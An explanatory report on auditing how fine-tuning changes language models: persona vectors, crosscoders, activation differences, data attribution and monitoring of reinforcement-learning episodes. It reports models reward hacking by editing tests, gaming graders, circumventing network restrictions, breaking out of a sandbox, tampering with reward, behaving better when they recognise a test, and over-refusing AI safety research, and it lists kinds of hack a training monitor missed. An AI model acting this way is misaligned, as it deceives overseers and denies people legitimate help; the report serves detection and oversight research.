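Distances between checkpoints show how much a model changed, and CKA can help find which layers changed, but neither shows what the change was about. If fine-tuning shifted the customer-service assistant's activations, the cause might be a politer tone, a list of new product names or a greater willingness to read out account details. Only the last would threaten the claim about personal data. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have several tools to distinguish such changes. Some test for a trait that the developer names in advance, and others search for any differences.

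### Activations and directions

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector of several thousand numbers for each token. Many interpretability tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the vector lies further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. This works well for some concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which intervening on a single direction strongly changed how readily a model refused requests. It also cites work suggesting that curved surfaces fit some concepts better than straight lines do.

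To measure a change along a direction, an analyst runs both checkpoints on the same text and subtracts the earlier mean activation from the later one to get the shift $\Delta$. The analyst then takes the dot product of $\Delta$ with the unit vector $\hat{v}$ in that direction. In two dimensions, with $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, a shift of $(1, 2)$ has a projection of 2.2. A shift of $(4, -3)$ is more than twice as long, but its projection is 0 because it is perpendicular to $\hat{v}$.

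### Persona vectors

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extract them as follows:

1. Write contrasting prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. They combined 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses per trait.
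2. Have another model score every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that miss the threshold on either.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each response, and then average over the responses in each group.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the eliciting ones. The result is the persona vector.

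They then check the vector by adding a scaled copy of it to the model's activations while the model writes. If this strengthens the trait and random vectors don't, the vector is probably related to the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, after only 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A developer who uses one fixed vector to track a trait over a long pretraining run may therefore see changes in how the model represents the trait as well as changes in the trait itself. This is less of a concern for a short fine-tuning run.

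The projection also needs to be divided by the length of the total shift. To compare emergent misalignment under low-rank and full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt built a misalignment direction from the model's misaligned and aligned answers. Training on insecure code gave projections of 15.1 at rank 1 and $-16.1$ with full fine-tuning. These are similar in size, but the total shifts had lengths of 88 and 154, so the cosines are 0.17 and $-0.10$.

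### How well the shift tracks behaviour

Barez and colleagues report that, in the original work, movement along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait after fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's results are a harder test because they measured the same models in several ways. On the answers they used to build the direction, the cosine fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and $-0.10$ under full fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned responses also fell in that order.

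They repeated the measurement on 200 unrelated answers from the original model, and every cosine was negative, even for the rank-1 model, which was the most misaligned. Full fine-tuning still had the lowest value, so changing the text did not change the ranking of the two methods. But a developer who took a negative value to mean there was no problem would have passed the most misaligned model. It seems safest to compare models with each other, especially with a reference run, instead of interpreting the sign.

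The shift can also appear without the behaviour. The one rank-32 run that showed almost no misalignment had a projection of 6.6, compared with 2.0 for a model trained on secure code with the same recipe. The result also depends on which vector the developer uses. Drake and Eberstadt built a second vector by Anthropic's procedure, without their evaluation data, and it overlapped only modestly with the first. The weight changes from low-rank training on insecure code were 3.7 times as concentrated on the first vector's direction as expected by chance. Drake and Eberstadt had expected the same pattern for the second vector, but no model exceeded 1.5 times the chance level.

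There is good evidence that the first direction affects behaviour. Adding it to a related model raised misaligned responses to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. But misalignment can also arise in other ways, and training against a persona reading can make it worse. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the direction *during* full fine-tuning on the medical data, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%.

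### Screening data before training

A developer can also project training data onto a persona vector before training. The idea is that text that already moves the original model's activations towards a trait will probably teach the trait. According to Barez and colleagues, this method could flag both whole datasets and individual examples in the original work.

A later attempt, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), was less successful. It compared two styles of training text for implanting the same seven false facts in a model with 27 billion weights. The researchers passed both styles through the original model and projected the activations onto eight trait directions. Only sycophancy differed consistently between the styles for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and the researchers did not consider it a clean signal of the misalignment they were studying. Poor directions are an unlikely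 explanation, since they had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits. The larger problem is that the method can reveal only the eight traits chosen beforehand, so the developer has to guess the right ones.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests another method of predicting unintended behaviour without fine-tuning. For one behaviour in a model with 32 billion weights, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the rate after training was 63.4%. That estimate was far too low, but the method is useful as a warning because searches of the data by keyword or meaning had predicted nothing. In a smaller model, the prediction took 449 seconds on one chip and fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds (42 minutes). When a trial run is that short, it is usually better to train the model and test it.

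### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Model diffing, in the sense that interpretability researchers use the term, compares the features of two checkpoints to find what training added, removed or altered. A feature here is a direction that software has learned from the activations, without anyone naming a trait first. The usual software is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

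$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the feature's strength on this token, which is zero for nearly all features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to train the autoencoder on the earlier one, apply it to both and rank the features by how much stronger they became. Barez and colleagues describe a study that used this method, then intervened on the top features to find which ones caused misaligned behaviour. But an autoencoder trained only on the earlier checkpoint may lack a feature for something the model learned later. Another method adapts the autoencoder in stages, changing the data and the model separately. Features that appear only with both the new model and the new data probably come from the fine-tuning.

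A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^A$ for the earlier model and $d_j^B$ for the later one. In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h^A - \tilde{h}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \tilde{h}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

where $\tilde{h}^A$ and $\tilde{h}^B$ are the reconstructed activations. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction of each model, and the last, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, keeps the number of active features small.

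If only the later model uses a feature, its direction for the earlier model should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^B \rVert - \lVert d^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^A \rVert, \lVert d^B \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature counts as new if its score is at least 0.9, lost if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the feature's direction has length 0.1 before training and 2.0 after, the score is 0.975, so the feature is new. Lengths of 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.55, so the feature is shared. Scores between these ranges suggest that training strengthened or weakened the feature. If both directions are long but point different ways, the two models represent the same concept differently.

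### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion weights. The original crosscoder identified 3,176 features as new in the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. The researchers traced these errors to two flaws in the L1 penalty.

**Complete shrinkage** affects features that are weak in one model. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 and its direction has true length $a$. The best length $d$ under the penalty minimises $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which gives $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with a true length of 1.0 in the chat model gets 0.8. If its true length in the base model is 0.15, it gets zero there, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 even though the base model has the feature.

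**Latent decoupling** occurs when the dictionary splits one concept into two entries, one for each model. The objective doesn't favour a single shared feature, because its penalty, $f(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert)$, equals the penalty for two separate ones, $f\lVert d^A \rVert + f\lVert d^B \rVert$. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly "new" and "lost" features that pointed in the same direction.

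They propose a test, latent scaling, and a better training objective, BatchTopK. Latent scaling finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best explains each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. Running the same fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two flaws is responsible. BatchTopK drops the length penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch. Most of the features identified as new using BatchTopK passed the test.

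Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affected behaviour. They gave the later layers of the chat model the base model's activations plus a chosen set of features, and measured the KL divergence from the normal chat model. Adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, while adding the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder, a high $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did not predict a larger effect. About 40% of the new BatchTopK features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so a comparison on plain text could easily miss them.

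False positives are still possible with BatchTopK. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, which current methods can't distinguish from a new feature, so they recommend treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. The crosscoder can also miss changes. In Minder and colleagues' tests, adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses, while adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A search that finds no worrying feature is therefore weak evidence that training added none.

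### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison sometimes works surprisingly well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) averages the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using only the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. To turn this average into words, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and read off the tokens it predicted. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which produced text resembling its training data.

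The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. These included models trained on false facts, bad advice and a word-guessing game. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

These models had unusually uniform training data, which probably explains why the traces were so clear. If every example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the constant difference, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With as many unrelated texts as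 training examples, the agent's average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the subject. Broad chat training left few or no readable traces.

The assistant's fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. Training only on customer-service transcripts might leave a readable trace of customer service in general, but a few dozen transcripts in which staff disclose personal details probably wouldn't stand out. The results also make it harder to judge other interpretability tools, because researchers often test them on narrowly trained models, whose changes may be much easier to find than those in a normal product.

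### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss landscape around a checkpoint without referring to any particular concept. It measures how quickly the set of almost equally good weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the checkpoint's, then for small $\epsilon$ it is roughly true that

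$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the LLC. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ in an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With loss $w^4$ the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second weight needs much less precision. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has an LLC of $d/2$, and any direction in which the weights can move freely lowers it. The LLC is therefore a measure of the model's effective complexity, which can be much smaller than its number of weights suggests.

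Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the checkpoint, the software takes many small steps. Each combines the gradient of a random batch, some random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\bar{L} - L(\theta^*)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L(\theta^*)$ the loss at the checkpoint and $\bar{L}$ the average loss along the walk. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72. In a flatter region the walk raises the loss less, and the estimate is lower.

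Researchers plot the LLC across checkpoints to look for stages of learning. Barez and colleagues report that, in transformers, changes in the LLC curve coincided with events identifiable by other means, such as the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it. In one set of models, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the loss curve showed only a small bump.

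The LLC of a single attention head gives more detail. In a two-layer transformer, heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves over training, which led researchers to a previously unknown group of heads that memorised common token sequences. The method is attractive as a diagnostic mainly because researchers don't need to specify what kind of head they are looking for.

The LLC's usefulness at large scale is still mostly unproven. The walk takes many gradient computations for every checkpoint, and the estimate depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, which is doubtful in the middle of a run. Researchers have demonstrated the single-head version only on toy models. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence is largely retrospective, meaning that researchers matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew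 about and have not yet used the LLC to predict one. Even a clear change in the curve shows only that something happened, and researchers need another tool to find out what.

### Using these findings as evidence

Interpretability teams at the leading companies are cautious about how far these methods can go. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and Anthropic's team has since done much the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the Anthropic team's shift over the previous year towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic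 runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. There is little reason to trust persona vectors or crosscoders more than these tools.

Barez and colleagues describe a simpler alternative to internal tools, in which a language model reads many pairs of responses from two checkpoints and proposes how their behaviour differs. It matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences. A developer should probably try this first, since it needs no access to the weights, and then use internal tools to investigate what it finds or to look for changes that the responses don't show.

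An internal finding becomes much stronger when several checks agree. For example, a crosscoder trained on the assistant and a checkpoint from the reference run might find a feature for account numbers that appears only in the assistant. Latent scaling could confirm that the feature is barely present in the reference checkpoint. Because sparse autoencoders don't always find the same features twice, the developer could also train a second crosscoder with another random seed and see whether the feature turns up again. If suppressing the feature then made the assistant decline requests it had been answering, and suppressing random features did not, the developer would have good evidence of how the new transcripts had weakened its refusals. If the crosscoder found no such feature, the claim about personal data would still depend almost entirely on the test requests.

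## Tracing a change to the training data

A comparison of checkpoints may show that the customer-service assistant has become more likely to read out account details, but to fix this the developer needs to know which transcripts caused the change. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Most methods compare gradients. Their estimates are often poor, so the developer should treat them as hypotheses to test by retraining.

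### TracIn

Suppose the developer writes a test example in which the assistant discloses another customer's address. The lower the model's loss on this reply, the more likely the model is to write it. One step of plain gradient descent on a single training example changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the test loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

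$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta_{t+1}) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) \approx g_{\text{test}} \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) = -\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a test gradient of $(1, 2)$, a training example with gradient $(3, 1)$ gives a dot product of 5, so training on it lowers the test loss by about 0.5. An example with gradient $(-2, 0)$ gives $-2$, so the loss rises by about 0.2. The test reply is one the assistant should never give, so the first example is suspect because it makes that reply more likely.

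Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this into a method called TracIn, which adds up the effects over saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn} = \sum_{c} \eta_c\; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_c) \cdot g_{\text{train}}(\theta_c)$$

A positive total means the example lowered the test loss. The sum assumes that the model saw each example once between checkpoints and that the gradients at the checkpoint resemble those at the actual step. The derivation also assumes one example per step and no momentum, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that unusual examples with very large gradients get scores that are too high. Dividing each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine, reduces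 this problem.

### Influence functions

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of training steps, but a developer usually wants to know how the finished model would differ if an example had been missing. Influence functions estimate this. They assume that training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient over all the data is zero. Giving one example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ disturbs that balance, and the weights move by some amount $\delta$ until the gradients cancel again. If $H$ is the Hessian, the table of curvatures, then to a first approximation

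$$H\delta + \epsilon\, g_{\text{train}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

The test loss therefore changes by $-\epsilon\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how steeply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move. For a single parameter, upweighting an example with gradient 2 by 0.01 moves the parameter by 0.002 if the curvature is 10, but by 0.2 if the curvature is 0.1. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix ignores curvature and leaves the dot product that TracIn computes at one checkpoint.

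A large model's Hessian is far too big to invert directly. The most common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. For a 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix, this requires storing about 50 million numbers instead of 600 trillion. A more basic problem is that influence functions assume the model is at a minimum of the loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that influence functions are very accurate for simple models whose loss has a single minimum, but the approximations used for neural networks are not guaranteed to be accurate.

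Their own method, MAGIC, avoids the assumption. It gives every training example an adjustable weight and differentiates the final test loss with respect to those weights, working backwards through every step of the training run. This takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the developer must repeat it for each test example. The method also needs a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so the developer sometimes has to alter the process first.

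### Making attribution affordable

The full gradient for one training example takes up as much space as the model itself. Most large-scale methods therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the result to one bit per number. The open-source attribution library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) lets developers reduce storage and computation further by computing gradients only for a LoRA adapter and by keeping the compressed gradients on disk to reuse for many test examples.

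MAGIC takes a lot of compute, mainly because it repeats the calculation for each test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) runs the calculation on weighted combinations of test examples instead and estimates the individual scores from the results.

Some methods don't compute gradients with respect to the weights. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) shows that projecting training data onto a persona vector roughly approximates an influence function. The simplest version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

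### Accuracy against actual retraining

Researchers usually test attribution with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and predict each model's test loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, using 400 retrained models:

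| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar gap in 2025 on a model with 2 billion weights. When they removed a random 1% of its fine-tuning data, MAGIC scored 0.97 and two older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset. They fixed the data order and all other randomness, so the result shows how well MAGIC predicts a single run.

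Low scores can partly reflect noise in the retrained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds relative to the variance between subsets, and $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset. On an image task, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. On a GPT-2 task, $\lambda$ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.96 with five retrainings. EK-FAC scored 0.46 on that task, even after averaging over ten models, so most of the shortfall came from the method.

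A developer with enough compute to run MAGIC should probably use it. But it requires the intermediate states of the training run, so outsiders who have only the final weights are limited to the weaker methods.

### Confirming a suspected cause

An attribution score is a prediction about retraining, and for fine-tuning data the developer can often test it directly:

1. Rank the training examples and decide how many to remove.
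2. Return to the checkpoint from just before training on the suspected data, and retrain without the top-ranked examples.
3. Retrain again with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because having less data can weaken a behaviour by itself.
4. Compare the models on prompts that played no part in the ranking, with enough seeds to distinguish the effect from noise between retrained runs.

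The developer can also alter the suspected data instead of removing it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how preference training accidentally taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with harmless formatting instructions. The paper reports that removing the top-ranked examples reduced this compliance by 63%, and that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those examples reduced it by 78%.

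The effect of removal can also be small even when the ranking is informative. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. No single answer represents misalignment, so they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. To rank the training examples by influence, they combined the answers' gradients, giving misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs. For each subset they removed, they trained 12 models on the remaining data. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it.

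The ranking clearly reflected real differences between examples, but removing the top fifth left most of the misalignment. Training on 5% of the data, even a random 5%, reproduced roughly the full effect. Someone who removed the top 5% and saw little change might wrongly conclude that those examples were harmless.

It helps to try the ranking first on a problem with a known cause. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained after each removal. When they removed nothing, 18.7% of responses were misaligned.

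| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share that was bad advice | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Removing examples at random cut the rate by almost 5 points, so the control matters. Having a language model read the data is a sensible first step when the bad examples are recognisable, but gradients are more useful when all the examples look equally bad. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, removing the examples that a harmful-content classifier rated worst made no significant difference.

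### Anthropic's excess refusals

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where Claude had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing "agentic safety" datasets, which made the model refuse too often when prompts had certain stylistic features.

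An imbalance like this can arise without any bad examples. Suppose one dataset contains 5,000 harmful requests written as formal task descriptions, each with a correct refusal, and another contains 500 harmless requests in the same style, each with a helpful answer. A model trained on both could learn to refuse requests because of their style. It would then refuse safety researchers who write that way, even though no training example concerned their work.

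Before changing the data, Anthropic showed that the stylistic features causally affected refusal rates. A developer can test this by writing the same requests with and without a feature and comparing how often the model refuses. Anthropic then corrected the imbalance without adding training data about AI safety research. This makes the fix better evidence for the diagnosis, because training on the refused requests would probably have reduced refusals whatever the cause. As with its other fixes, Anthropic kept the training data for the fix separate from the test that recreated the problem, and kept its wider audits out of the process. The account doesn't give refusal rates from before and after the correction, so outsiders can't judge how much of the excess it removed.

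### Where attribution fails

The refusals are an example of what Anthropic calls proxy misalignment, in which each piece of data looks harmless but the whole teaches something unwanted. Methods that score training examples one at a time handle this badly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of data, where a behaviour appears if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour.

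Rosser and Lee found that an assistant's broad habits were especially hard to trace. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to trace seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Except for refusals, removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by attribution generally reduced a behaviour no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same behaviours. Their explanation is that the model had already learned these habits in an earlier stage, and that almost any assistant training would bring them out. If so, they were searching the wrong dataset. The experiment used a shortened version of the real fine-tuning,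 so behaviours may be easier to trace in the full version.

Attribution methods also miss the effect of data order. In LeDoux's arithmetic experiment, only the order of the examples differed, so no list of influential examples could explain the results. MAGIC predicts the effect of changing the data while keeping the order fixed. To test whether order matters, the developer has to retrain on the same data in a different order.

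The model may also generalize from its training in ways that no single example shows. Kowal and colleagues note that attribution from a single test reply tends to find training text with similar wording, even when the developer wants to trace a broader trait. They replaced the test reply with a direction in the activations that represents the trait, and this identified the data behind emergent misalignment more reliably. As with persona vectors, the developer must choose the trait in advance.

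Sometimes the original cause is a reward, not a training example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without these words, and found that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured the outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Attribution on that data could have found these examples, but not the reward that had encouraged the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

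## Monitoring what the model does during reinforcement learning

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward, and catching such a habit early means looking at what the model does to earn its rewards. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task. It includes the prompt, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), any actions it takes, its answer and the reward. The environment is the software that sets the task, carries out the model's actions and computes the reward. Large runs produce far too many episodes for people to read, so developers combine several partial checks.

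### Two reasons for a rising reward

Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, and over a week its pass rate rises from 40% to 70%. It may have learned to write better programs, or it may have learned to edit the tests, in which case it could still be solving only 40% of the tasks and cheating on another 30%. Editing the tests would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, and the loss and gradients may not reveal the difference either.

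In 2025, OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. A second model, which read the first model's reasoning and actions, was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests.

Some model habits are hard to anticipate with a metric. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

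### Vetting environments before training

Hacks are easiest to deal with before the model finds them. In its April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes checking environments for possible hacks and for prompts that don't match their rewards. For example, a prompt might ask for a short summary while the reward counts the facts in it. The check found numerous problems, which Anthropic fixed, but some flawed environments still reached training. Anthropic has not measured how effective the check is. It could do so by planting known faults in copies of sound environments. If the check found 40 of 50 planted faults, its recall (the share of real problems it detects) would be about 80% for faults of that kind.

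A separate check screened for environments that might teach the model to seek power. The criteria were whether a task rewarded pursuing goals in the real world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn reward. No environment scored highly, and human reviewers found nothing concerning in the highest-scoring ones. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a check assumes the model will do the task as designed. If the task is broken or too difficult, the model may earn its reward in a way the check doesn't cover.

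This objection matters because Anthropic has found that environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In one experiment, it trained a model on 80 real environments with known opportunities for hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was working in), attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several public models. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious harm, although training on 80 of them together involves much more exposure than a normal run would.

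Tests of the finished model may not reveal such a problem. In a similar experiment that thezvi discusses, a model trained to seek reward hacked much less when researchers presented a task as a test for reward hacking. It also still looked fairly well aligned when nothing in the context suggested a grader. Episodes from training are useful partly because they show the model in the situations where it learned to hack.

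### Comparing reward with a held-out measure

A held-out measure is a second check of the same work that does not affect the reward. For programming tasks, it can be a set of tests that the model cannot read or edit.

For example, the developer takes 1,000 episodes from the start of a week and 1,000 from the end. The share that pass the visible tests has risen from 60% to 80%, but the share that pass the hidden tests has risen only from 55% to 57%. The 2-point rise on the hidden tests is within sampling error, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The gap between the two scores has grown from 5 points to 23.

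The developer can investigate the gap by first reading the episodes that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The gap does not prove that the model is cheating, because the hidden tests may cover harder cases. Where there is no automatic check, people can score the episodes. The customer-service company could have experienced staff grade 200 of the assistant's training conversations each week without seeing the rewards.

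A hack that raises both the reward and the held-out score leaves no gap between them. If one language model sets the reward and a similar one provides the held-out score, both may give a high score to a confidently written wrong answer.

### Training monitors

A training monitor, usually another language model given a description of what to look for, reads episodes and flags concerning behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, the company reviewed several hundred thousand of Mythos Preview's training episodes with tools that summarise transcripts and then summarise the summaries. The model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on the task. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In 300,000 episodes, that would be 150 attempts and 30 successes, far too few to notice in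 an average reward.

Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on two kinds of known bad data. The component reliably detected all the datasets that earlier research had used to produce emergent misalignment. It also detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. The hacks it missed were of four kinds:

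- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor classed this as inefficient tool use. It would have been a hack if it had worked.
- The model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for tasks that offered "free points".
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.
- The prompt had described the hack as permissible. Anthropic sometimes does this on purpose, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that a model which learns the hack is less likely to learn a general habit of misbehaving.

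The middle two are the most worrying because episodes of either kind can look like ordinary work to anyone who doesn't know the right answer or the grading criteria. Giving the monitor the answer key and the reward code would probably help.

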